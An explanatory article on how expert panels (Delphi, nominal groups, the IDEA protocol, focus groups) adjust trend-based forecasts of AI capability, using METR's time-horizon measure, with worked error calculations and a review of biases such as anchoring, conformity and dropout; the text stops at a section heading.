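# Expert panels for adjusting AI timeline and capability forecasts

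## How a panel revises a trend forecast

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence often begin with a trend line. An analyst plots a measure of what AI systems can do against the systems' release dates, fits a curve and extends it past the last point. This procedure, called extrapolation, includes no judgment about whether the trend will last. A company planning next year's safeguards, a ministry or a research funder then has to decide whether to believe the resulting number or date.

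People who know the field can review a trend forecast and change it. A change that people make to the output of a formula is called a judgmental adjustment. Organisers can collect these adjustments from a panel using the nominal group technique, Delphi, the IDEA protocol or a focus group. These methods differ mainly in who learns what the others think, and when.

### From a trend line to a number

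The best-known AI trend of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. They ran 13 AI models on these tasks and fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each model. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. This measures the difficulty of tasks the model can manage, in human working time, not how long the model itself runs.

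Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. A quantity that doubles at a steady interval follows the formula

level(t) = level(0) × 2^(t/d)

where level(0) is the starting level, t the time since the start and d the doubling time, in the same unit as t. Turned round, the formula gives the date at which the trend reaches a target L: t = d × log₂(L / level(0)).

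Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. A working month is 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. At METR's estimate of 196 days (about seven months) per doubling, that takes about four years, so the trend reaches month-long tasks in early 2029. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in the same way from their own fit and put the date between late 2028 and early 2031.

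That answer shifts by more than two years depending on which past period the analyst extrapolates. When METR (2026) repeated its measurements with more tasks, it got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. With the same one-hour start, the formula gives late 2027 for month-long tasks if the doubling time is 131 days, and the end of 2026 if it is 89 days.

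Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page which METR updates as it tests new models, reports that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR decided against an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowing, and because the left half of an S looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The data so far therefore cannot show where the ceiling is, if there is one, so any estimate of it has to come from elsewhere, such as from people who know how many chips will be available.

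A panelist may accept the trend line as a description of METR's benchmark but reject it as a forecast of real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, though the trend over time looked similar. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is widening.

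### What a regime change is

Everything so far assumes that the same process produced all the data points and will continue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

A regime change is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, such as a shift to a faster growth rate. A noisy measurement can look like one at first, because it may put a single model above the line before the next models return to it. A one-time jump in capability can also look like one. If capability jumps by a factor J and then grows at its old pace, each later capability level arrives earlier by d × log₂(J), where d is the doubling time, and an analyst who notices can correct the forecast by shifting the line up. A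 change in growth rate is more serious because the old line's error keeps growing. If the doubling time drops from six months to three, the old line predicts a fourfold rise after one year when the true rise is sixteenfold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 4. After two years it is too low by a factor of 16.

Forecasters must usually act before they can tell these cases apart. Lee (2026) described an example from that spring in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the previous leader's figure from two months earlier, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or sixteen months of progress at the 131-day rate. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent speed-up was real or a statistical artefact.

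Two weeks later, the research group Epoch AI published a firmer answer, based on more data, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models not used in the fit, chiefly over the following six months. On three measures, including METR's horizon, a pair of straight lines predicted better than a single one. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other was for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine the new rate precisely, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration. Progress may have sped up again since. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic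 using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### The nominal group technique

The name covers two procedures, and the older one does not produce a forecast. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed it in 1968 for social planning, according to the planning toolkit SSWM, usually for groups of 9 to 12 people. They wanted ideas in order of priority. Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, gives four steps:

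1. Each member silently writes down ideas.
2. The members go round the table, and a recorder notes each idea in brief.
3. The group discusses every idea on the list, to clarify and evaluate it.
4. Each member votes privately on the ideas' priority, and the votes decide the group's ranking.

University of Wisconsin-Extension (2017) allows five to ten minutes for the silent writing and treats the list as useful even without a vote. A panel could use this method to answer a question like "what might slow the AI trend in the next two years?" The result would be a ranked list of reasons, without an estimate of how much the trend would slow.

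Forecasters use a different sequence for numbers, also called estimate-talk-estimate. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, describe three steps. Members first write down their own estimates without consulting anyone. They then discuss the problem freely, face to face. Finally, they separate and estimate again alone, and the organiser combines these last estimates into the group's answer. In Graefe and Armstrong's own sessions, members sat at three tables for the private steps and at one for the discussion, and the group's answer was the median of the final estimates. In forecasting, "nominal group technique" means this numerical form, as it does from here on.

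### Delphi

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented Delphi at RAND in the 1950s for a military problem. It keeps the exchange of views and removes the meeting. Graefe and Armstrong list four features:

- **Anonymity.** The participants do not know who gave which answer.
- **Iteration.** They answer the same question more than once.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons.
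- **Statistical combination.** The group's answer is an average, normally the median, of the last round's estimates.

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) follows one question from RAND's first long-range Delphi, held in 1964, through four questionnaires. The question was what the world's population would be in the year 2000. In the first questionnaire, experts each give a number and rate their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. In the second, they see the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) and give a revised number with reasons. Experts with low estimates cited birth control and rising prosperity, and those with high estimates cited medical advances and better farming. In the third, the experts read those reasons and say which ones fail to convince them, and why. In the fourth, they also read the counter-arguments and give a final figure, and the median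 of these figures is the panel's answer. Brown also records that the participants made their estimates by projecting birth rates, death rates and net growth, so they too were extrapolating, but from parts of the total.

OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes a later, lighter version of the process. It suggests 5 to 20 experts with varied expertise, equal weights and usually two or three rounds, because more people drop out with each round. The experts' answers should vary less by the end, but they do not have to agree. The facilitator has considerable influence because he or she writes the summary, and may point the panel to answers outside the interquartile range and the arguments behind them. Summaries also vary a good deal between panels. Brown's experts saw a median, a range and a digest of arguments, whereas the software that Graefe and Armstrong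 used showed every individual estimate, with its confidence bounds and comments.

The distinction between Delphi and nominal groups is not strict. OTexts classifies estimate-talk-estimate as a variant of Delphi in which the experts may talk between rounds, and warns that the loudest person may then have undue influence.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a Delphi variant with two rounds of private estimates and one discussion between them. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran it remotely with 76 participants, randomly divided into eight groups, on 14 questions about upcoming events on the Great Barrier Reef. The participants investigated each question and gave a private first estimate. They then saw how their answers compared with the others', discussed the differences with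 a facilitator, and gave a second private estimate. The researchers combined the second estimates mathematically, without requiring consensus.

For quantities, the protocol replaces "what is your estimate?" with four questions:

1. What is the highest the value could plausibly be?
2. What is the lowest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in per cent, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

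Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to curb overconfidence. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to convert their intervals to the same level before combining them. A common method stretches or shrinks each side of the interval in proportion. For a target level S and a stated confidence C, the new lower bound is best − (best − lowest) × S/C, and the upper bound works the same way. An expert who gives a highest value of 80 hours, a lowest of 20 and a best guess of 40, with 60% confidence, then has an 80% interval of about 13 to 93 hours. For the probability of a yes-or-no event, it is enough to ask for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, as in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*.

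Panels spend much of their discussion settling what the question means. Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. If one expert assumes 50% and another assumes 80% without saying so, their forecasts will differ by more than two doublings even if they agree about the rate of progress.

To avoid anchoring experts on a number, Hemming and colleagues showed them past data only where it was public and the question would have been unclear without it. A panel correcting a trend forecast must see the forecast at some point, but the organiser can collect the first private estimates before revealing it.

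### Focus groups

A focus group is a moderated group interview. The moderator brings a list of topics, lets participants respond to one another, and afterwards sorts the record into themes. SSWM contrasts focus groups with nominal groups, which have a more structured discussion and end with a list of preferred options.

A focus group gives the organiser participants' reasons in their own words, including reasons the organiser had not thought of. For example, people who build data centres might mention a delay in power connections that no benchmark reflects. But a focus group does not produce a numerical estimate. A moderator who reports that "the group felt the trend was too fast" is making an estimate on the group's behalf, probably with extra weight on those who spoke most, and nobody can score it later. To adjust a forecast, the organiser needs to have each participant privately write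 down a figure and a range at the end. If participants also do this before the discussion, the session becomes a nominal group.

### Where in the forecast the panel acts

A panel can replace the forecast altogether. The organiser asks experts directly for the year in which AI will reach some milestone, and they each weigh trends, theory and hunches however they like. Surveys of AI researchers work like this, though most have only one round and no feedback.

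The panel can instead adjust the forecast's output. Members see a forecast such as "80 hours by next December" and move it up or down. This lets anyone later compare both the formula's number and the panel's with the outcome. But experts may double count by raising the forecast because of a recent acceleration that the fitted doubling time already includes.

A panel can also supply the forecast's inputs. The experts estimate the doubling time, the starting level or the relevant threshold, and a formula calculates the forecast. Brown already had this use in mind in 1968, for variables that a model needs but nobody can measure. More recently, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per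 success. Following the IDEA protocol, experts estimate how much a given benchmark score would change each factor. A computer then draws thousands of random values from their ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly losses, so no expert has to estimate the total.

Where a panel adjusts a forecast affects how its errors spread. In the doubling formula, the waiting time is proportional to the doubling time d, so a panel that sets d 20% too long makes every waiting time 20% too long. That can mean an error of months for a near target and years for a distant one. A panel that adjusts each output separately can be wrong about one date and right about another.

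### An invented example

In this invented example, the best public model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and the trend is a doubling every four months. The forecast for twelve months ahead is therefore 10 × 2^(12/4) = 80 hours. Five experts see this forecast, and each writes down their own estimate with a reason. They then read one another's reasons, without names attached, and estimate again.

| Expert | First estimate (hours) | Reason | Second estimate (hours) |
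|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | New data centres are late, so the next models will be small | 40 |
| B | 50 | Recent gains came only on tasks that a program can score | 60 |
| C | 60 | A fit over a longer period gives a doubling time of 4.6 months | 70 |
| D | 90 | The last three models all landed above the line | 90 |
| E | 160 | AI now does much of the research | 120 |
| **Median** | **60** | | **70** |

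The panel first cut the trend forecast from 80 hours to 60, then raised it to 70 after exchanging reasons. The final answer amounts to a doubling time of 4.3 months instead of 4. The first-round median is what the organiser would have got by polling five people who never interact. Forecasters call such a figure a simple average, or a staticized group, and the exchange of reasons is useful only to the extent that it improves on that figure.

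The method of combining estimates also affects the result. The mean of the first estimates is 78 hours, because expert E's 160 pulls it up, and the mean of the second is 76. An organiser who used means would have reported that the panel broadly accepted the trend. The range of estimates also narrowed, from 30–160 hours to 40–120. That could reflect good arguments or deference, and the table doesn't show which.

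### Measuring the error

The basic measure of accuracy for a forecast of a quantity or date is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the true value in either direction. If the horizon after twelve months turns out to be 100 hours, the trend misses by 20 hours, the first-round median by 40 and the final median by 30. If it turns out to be 50 hours, the errors are 30, 10 and 20 hours, respectively. Exchanging reasons moved this panel towards the trend line, which helped in the first case and hurt in the second, so a single resolved question is very little evidence of how well a method works.

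For quantities that grow by doubling, it makes more sense to measure errors as ratios, because a miss of 20 hours is large when the true value is 20 hours and trivial when it is 2,000. Brown describes an early RAND experiment that scored each group by the absolute value of log(x/T), summed over the questions, where x is the group's median and T is the true answer. Base-2 logarithms give the error in doublings. If the true value is 100 hours, the trend forecast of 80 is off by 0.32 doublings, or a little over a month of progress at four months per doubling. The panel's forecast of 70 is off by about two months.

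Ranges need their own measures. Hemming and colleagues call an expert calibrated if the stated intervals contain the truth as often as they should, such as eight times in ten for 80% intervals, and informative if the intervals are narrow. Experts usually have to trade one for the other, since a wide enough interval will always contain the truth.

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for the probability of a yes-or-no event. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Complete confidence scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Say the five experts also judged whether the horizon would pass 60 hours, and their median probability rose from 50% to 60% between rounds. Their score would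 improve from 0.25 to 0.16 if the horizon passes 60 hours and worsen to 0.36 if it does not. The trend line gives only a single estimate of 80 hours, so the analyst has to put an error band around it to get a probability that can be fairly compared with the panel's. Some authors use the original form of the score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so always answering 50% scores 0.5.

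## Why panels should reduce error, and the biases that stop them

Averaging several experts' forecasts can reduce error because one expert's overestimate cancels part of another's underestimate. The more alike their mistakes are, the less they cancel. Delphi and similar methods also let the experts influence one another, which can make each of them better informed but can also make their mistakes more alike.

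### What averaging removes

Suppose that n experts forecast the same quantity, and measure their errors in doublings. Part of each expert's error is a bias, b, which is the same for everyone and points the same way on question after question. The rest differs between experts and between questions, and has variance s². The correlation r describes how far any two experts' varying errors go together: it is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err alike. The mean of the n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

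b² + s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

Averaging does not change b. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each r × s², divided by n². This gives the rest of the formula. As n grows, the total approaches b² + r × s², the shared error, which adding more experts of the same kind cannot reduce.

Suppose s² = 1, so that a typical expert is off by a factor of two, and let r = 0.3 and b = 0. A single expert's expected squared error is 1, and the mean of ten experts has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The figure is 0.44 for five experts, 0.34 for twenty and 0.31 for a hundred. With errors this correlated, the mean of ten experts is less accurate than the mean of three independent ones. That may be why researchers have had trouble finding any effect of panel size. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe two experiments with Delphi panels,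 one with 5 to 11 members and the other with 3 to 11, neither of which found clear differences in accuracy.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) points out that, whatever the experts' errors look like, their mean forecast is never further from the truth than they are on average, and their median is at least as close as half of them. But this only compares the panel with a member picked at random. The panel can still do worse than its best member or a trend line.

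The formula also assumes that s² is well behaved. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied expert panels on questions with known answers and concluded that percentage errors have very fat tails. A few enormous errors can then dominate a mean, and adding experts reduces error more slowly than the formula predicts. Medians and logarithms limit the effect of these extreme errors.

### How discussion can make the average worse

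Discussion lowers s² but also raises r. Members correct misunderstandings and pick up facts, so each becomes more accurate, but they also hear the same arguments, so their remaining errors become more alike. Suppose a discussion cuts s² from 1 to 0.7 and raises r from 0.3 to 0.6. Each member's expected squared error falls by 30%, but that of the ten experts' mean rises by about a fifth, from 0.37 to 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.45. With the same cut in s², the discussion would have reduced the panel's error only if r had stayed below about 0.48.

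| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one expert's error (s²) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between experts (r) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Squared error of one expert, no bias | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Squared error of the mean of ten, no bias | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Squared error of one expert, b = 1 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Squared error of the mean of ten, b = 1 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| Variance of the answers around one another | 0.70 | 0.28 |

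Until the question resolves, an organiser can observe only the last row, which equals s² × (1 − r). After the discussion, the standard deviation of the answers falls from 0.84 to 0.53 doublings, but the panel's typical error rises from 0.61 to 0.67, so the spread is now smaller than the error. An organiser who sees only that the experts agree more closely would still naturally report a more certain forecast.

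The rows with b = 1 show the effect of an unforeseen regime change. When the doubling time falls from six months to three, as in the earlier example, experts who all extend the old trend have b = 1 after six months and b = 2 after a year. Averaging ten experts removes 63% of a single expert's squared error when there is no bias, 32% when b = 1, and 13% when b = 2. The spread of the answers is the same in all three cases because b shifts every answer equally, so the organiser can't detect the bias from the panel's replies.

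### The theory of errors

Delphi's developers needed a reason to expect a second round to make the panel's answer more accurate, not just increase agreement. The argument now called the theory of errors divides the experts into those who keep their estimates after seeing the panel's first result, whom Dalkey called holdouts, and swingers, who revise theirs, mostly towards the group. If well-informed people have better grounds for their answers and so move less, the holdouts will on average be nearer the truth. The group's mean lies between the holdouts' mean and the swingers' mean, so when the swingers move towards the group, its mean moves towards that of the holdouts.

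Suppose the true value is 100 hours. Two holdouts estimate 90 and 100, and three swingers estimate 20, 30 and 40. The group's mean is 56 hours. If each swinger moves halfway to 56, their estimates become 38, 43 and 48, the mean rises to about 64, and the median rises from 40 to 48.

The median is harder to shift than this suggests. A Delphi organiser normally sends back the median, which here is 40, and if the swingers moved only towards 40, the median would stay there. Dalkey saw this problem. The median can improve only if some people cross it, and convergence gives them no reason to. They have to learn something between rounds or reconsider their estimates.

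The theory also assumes that panelists who know more change their estimates less. If the truth in the example is 30 hours, the same changes move the panel further from it. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Jolson and Rossow (1971) in which panels from a computing company and the navy answered factual questions. The panels became more accurate over the rounds when the questions came from their own field and less accurate when they did not. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, also reported results in line with the theory. In AI forecasting, a panelist may hold firm because they have publicly committed to a date rather than because they know more.

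### What Dalkey found at RAND

Dalkey and his colleagues ran their experiments in 1968, mostly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to estimate them, and the researchers could score the estimates. Between rounds, the students normally saw only the median and the lower and upper quartiles of their group's answers.

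On any one question, the spread of the first answers only weakly predicted the error of their median, with a correlation of 0.26. When Dalkey averaged over many questions, however, error rose almost in a straight line with spread. The line was steeper than it would have been if the answers were random draws centred on the truth, and Dalkey took the difference as a measure of bias.

He also found reason to doubt that reading when, in two experiments, he asked each student for quartiles instead of a single number. The distributions he built from these were about three times as wide as the spread of the single answers, and the excess error nearly disappeared when measured against that wider spread. The students may have been more uncertain than their single answers suggested.

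Feedback modestly improved the medians. The median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. The students' answers converged on the median much more strongly than the median improved. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the larger the change tended to be. Dalkey called this the "pull of the median". He also described a much weaker pull of the true answer, with students changing their answers more when their first answers were further from it, perhaps because some suspected they were wrong.

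The median's error was larger, relative to the spread, in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. When a group's first median was close to the truth, revision on average made it worse. He suggested skipping the second round for such questions if organisers could identify them.

These results partly confirmed the theory of errors. Holdouts were more accurate in the first round than swingers. But convergence could not explain all of the improvement, because the full group beat its holdouts on 125 questions in the second round, up from 94 in the first. Dalkey supposed that the feedback brought out information the students had not used at first, but he could not say how.

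The students who rated their own knowledge highest were, as a subgroup, no more accurate than the whole group. But a group's average self-rating indicated which questions it would get right. The typical error was about 15% on questions with low spread and high average self-ratings, and more than a factor of five on questions with high spread and low self-ratings.

These results come from paid students with no reputation at stake, estimating quantities that were already known. Dalkey thought that forecasts behaved in much the same way but asked for better-controlled tests. Among experts, however, Cooke found that agreement between panel members did not predict how well the panel performed. A narrow range of forecasts from a panel on AI is therefore poor grounds for confidence.

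### Anchoring on a supplied number

People who see a number before they estimate tend to stay too close to it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974, and Rowe and Wright warn that a single figure in the wording of a question can have the same effect. A panel that adjusts a trend forecast is especially exposed, because its task starts from a number. Suppose the trend gives 80 hours and every expert would have said 160 from the evidence alone. If each moves only halfway, measured in doublings, the panel's forecast is about 113 hours, which is half a doubling too low. Averaging does not help, because the anchor biases every expert in the same direction.

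The panel's own feedback is also an anchor. Dalkey's students must have been using the reported figures as targets, because many more of them moved exactly to the nearest quartile than he would have expected if they had only been drifting towards the median.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, went further and gave participants false feedback. The 21 participants rated the importance of nine goals on a scale from 1 to 9. For the goal of keeping costs down, the researchers altered the first-round distribution enough to change its mean markedly. In the next round, some participants moved towards the false mean. After seeing genuine feedback they mostly moved back, but the average was still slightly lower in the fourth round (5.86) than in the first (6.14). Since the ratings were value judgments, there was no way to tell whether the participants had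 become less accurate, but they had moved towards an opinion that nobody in the group had expressed.

Asking experts for private estimates before they see the trend forecast limits anchoring, as does the IDEA protocol's order of questions. Dalkey proposed telling participants only how their answers ranked in the group, so that they would not see a median to move toward. These measures protect the first round better than later ones. Experts who follow AI closely will already know the trend, whatever order the questions come in.

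### Conformity and Sackman's critique

Agreement reached under social pressure looks the same on a questionnaire as agreement reached through argument. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found some sign of the difference when they gave their participants a second questionnaire at the end. Those who had moved closest to the majority were less satisfied with the process and had found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. The researchers suspected that anonymity, which was meant to free people from pressure, had let some of them give in on paper while keeping their original views.

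Harold Sackman, a researcher at RAND, where Delphi originated, reviewed about 150 Delphi studies in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and compared the method with professional standards for psychological tests and opinion questionnaires. One of his central charges was that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues and loose definitions of an expert, and held that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. He argued that nobody could trust forecasts that researchers had not checked against outcomes, and recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its validity. In the book version, *Delphi Critique* (1975), he illustrated "specious consensus" with the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a still point of light in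 a dark room seems to move and people who watch it together come to agree on how far.

According to OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* soon devoted a whole 1975 issue to responses to Sackman's critique. Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, but he conceded that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and listed questions for further research. Twiss, another writer on forecasting, replied that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, though he thought that RAND's decision to publish them gave them some weight.

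Sackman and his critics were both partly right. Sackman judged Delphi against good questionnaire practice and acknowledged that he had not compared its accuracy with that of trend extrapolation or any other forecasting method. He suggested, but did not claim to have proved, that most Delphi results were probably invalid. His advice to use a more scientific questionnaire is also of little help to an organiser who needs a forecast within days. But he was right to demand checkable outcomes, and his critics' complaint about missing evidence applied to Delphi too. O'Brien reviewed the previous 25 years of research and concluded that the technique's validity was still unestablished. Researchers have since met part of Sackman's demand with experiments, although Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, argued that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways.

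One of organisers' two main defences against false consensus is to show forecasters each other's reasons. Rowe and Wright gave some of their forecasters no feedback, some only averages and some only the others' reasons. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least often, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate, and their group improved most. Those who saw averages made larger changes but did not tend to become more accurate. Dalkey had found no benefit from adding reasons to the median and quartiles, so the gain may depend on leaving out the statistics, or on having participants with useful reasons to share.

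The other defence is to stop when answers are stable instead of waiting for agreement. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer counted how many people would have had to change their answer to turn one round's distribution into the next. For one goal, it was 6 of the 21 participants (29%) between the first and second rounds and 2 (10%) between the second and third. About 15% of participants changed their answer even when it was already the most common one, so the researchers treated any change below 15% as noise. A panel split firmly into two camps passes this test, and the organiser can report the split.

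### Dominant members

In face-to-face groups, the person who talks most has a large influence on the result, and Dalkey noted that talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. This was a main reason for making Delphi anonymous. Nominal groups protect against this only by making the final estimates private, which Rowe and Wright think may not be enough.

Giving a knowledgeable member the final say does not remove the problem. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by Sniezek in which groups chose one member to decide for them. The groups were fairly good at picking the right person, but the chosen members changed their forecasts after the discussion, always towards the group's average, and became less accurate. Anonymity would have hidden the chosen member's identity without removing the temptation to follow the average.

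### Who sits on the panel

An organiser who recruits a panel also chooses its assumptions. Officials, academics and engineers from the same few laboratories share data and read the same papers, which raises r before discussion begins. Johnston, a critic cited by OBrien, argued that people with the highest standing in a field understand its present well because they helped create it, but are not necessarily the best guides to its future.

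There is little evidence that experts answer differently from other people. OBrien reports a two-round Delphi on home communications in which the answers of 26 experts and 25 housewives differed very little. Welty gave 192 engineering students, and then 43 sociology students, a questionnaire about technology and values that 58 senior scientists and administrators had already answered, and found no significant differences. Sackman took such results as a sign that expertise added nothing. The results don't establish this, because nobody scored the answers for accuracy. Two groups that agree about the future may both be right, or may both be repeating what everyone believed at the time.

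Studies that do compare forecasts with outcomes are more useful. OBrien cites a study of eight sets of expert forecasts of US gross national product between 1953 and 1963. The experts missed by an average of $10 billion, while repeating the previous year's increase missed by $12 billion. OBrien regards these errors as effectively the same, but the experts' error was a sixth smaller, which could matter for a government's budget.

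Rowe and Wright recommend choosing people who know the subject and have different kinds of expertise. For a forecast of AI time horizons, the panel would include someone who builds data centres, someone who designs benchmarks, and someone who studies how firms adopt software. Their mistakes should have less in common than those of three machine-learning researchers. But each of them knows less about the others' parts of the question, so s² may be higher.

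### Who stays to the end

Delphi participants drop out, and not at random. In the same 1975 collection as the false-feedback experiment, Jillson's *The National Drug-Abuse Policy Delphi* reports that 24 of 35 panel members completed the first questionnaire and 25 the second. This was unusually good, as she had expected only about half to complete the second. But while all nine researchers answered both times, only five of the nine policymakers did. Researchers made up 26% of the panel and 38% of its first-round responses.

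Dropout improves a panel if the weakest forecasters leave, but harms it if those who leave are the busiest or are tired of defending an unpopular view. Rowe and Wright say that nobody has settled whether it helps or harms. In the invented panel of five, expert E expected fast progress and gave the highest estimates. Had E left after the first round, the final median would have been 65 hours instead of 70 and the range 40 to 90 instead of 40 to 120, with no change in anyone's opinion. Organisers can limit the number of rounds and compare the first answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed, which at least shows the direction in which the panel has shifted.

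### Desirability bias and overconfidence

People tend to think that what they want is likely to happen. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, when overall survival rates for new businesses were as low as 33%. The evidence from Delphi panels is thinner. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi and found that the forecasts had been too optimistic. Wishful thinking could explain that result, but so could a failure to allow for delays.

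Panelists' wishes may bias AI forecasts in opposite directions, since a panelist can hope for rapid progress or fear it. Anonymity hides these wishes but does not remove them. Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo proposed a better remedy, which is to treat the case as one of a class. Panelists would first estimate how often exponential trends in computing have continued at the same rate for another two years, and only then consider what is special about the current trend.

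Overconfidence shows up mostly in ranges that are too narrow. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* lists it among the faults that researchers have repeatedly found in expert judgment. It also notes that even mathematical psychologists put too much faith in small samples. Three new AI models in a row above the trend line would be such a sample. Cooke found that experts' failures to capture the truth in their 90% ranges are much less related to one another than the errors of their best guesses. Combining several experts' ranges should therefore correct more of the error than combining their point estimates.

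The format of the question also matters. Sniezek and Buckley gave students general-knowledge questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The students were overconfident about individual answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. Rowe and Wright therefore prefer frequencies to single probabilities. They also suggest asking for both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, to check that the two add up to one.

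### Question wording

Rowe and Wright describe a 1940 survey in which 96% of Americans surveyed said they believed in freedom of speech. Only 22% said yes when the question specified that this included letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. The longer question was more precise, but the word "radicals" was also emotionally loaded, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that people also choose differently depending on whether an option is described by how many will survive or how many will die, even when the figures are equivalent. Rowe and Wright advise stating both. They also report that people give more extreme answers as odds than as probabilities, and that many people's probabilities add up to more than one when there are several possible outcomes. An organiser who asks for the chances of slow, medium and fast AI progress should therefore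 check that they add up to one.

Good wording makes experts less likely to answer different questions without knowing it. It can also hide disagreement. If a question defines progress by a benchmark that all the panelists distrust, they may agree closely on the score but disagree completely about what it would mean.

### The mistake everyone makes

Anonymity and private second estimates keep r down, and exchanging facts and reasons lowers s². Nothing in the procedures reliably reduces b, because the feedback consists of the panel's own answers. If all the experts have extrapolated the same trend from the same chart, each round gives them back that forecast with a median and a range. All the extra feedback that Dalkey tried also consisted of opinions, and he thought that new hard information might have a different effect.

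Recruiting people who see the subject differently can turn part of a shared error into visible disagreement. Suppose again that the doubling time is about to halve. Seven of ten experts extend the old trend and three expect the change. After six months, the seven forecasts are one doubling too low and the other three are right. The mean on a doubling scale is 0.7 too low, so its squared error is 0.49, compared with 1 if all ten had extended the old trend. The median is still one doubling too low. Organisers prefer medians because they guard against one eccentric answer, but a median also discards a minority that is right.

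In a second round, the three experts who expected a break learn that most of the panel disagrees with them, which makes it harder to keep their forecasts. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, concluded that people are most likely to change their minds for good reason in a varied group that protects minority opinions. For a panel on AI, that means reporting the whole distribution with the minority's reasons. The user can then see that some experts expected a break, but not whether they are right.

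An organiser can also correct a bias that past questions have revealed. If a panel's forecasts were half a doubling too low on ten resolved questions, it is reasonable to raise its next forecast by that much. When a regime change occurs, however, the panel's only recorded errors come from the old trend, and a correction based on them could even move the forecast in the wrong direction.

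## Laboratory comparisons of panel procedures

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have tested panel procedures by giving the same questions to groups that work in different ways. The participants are usually students, and the researchers can usually look up the answers, so scoring is easy. These experiments can show whether discussion or written feedback improves on a simple average of people's separate estimates, but not whether a panel improves on a fitted trend line, because the groups do not start from one.

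### Four procedures and ten percentages

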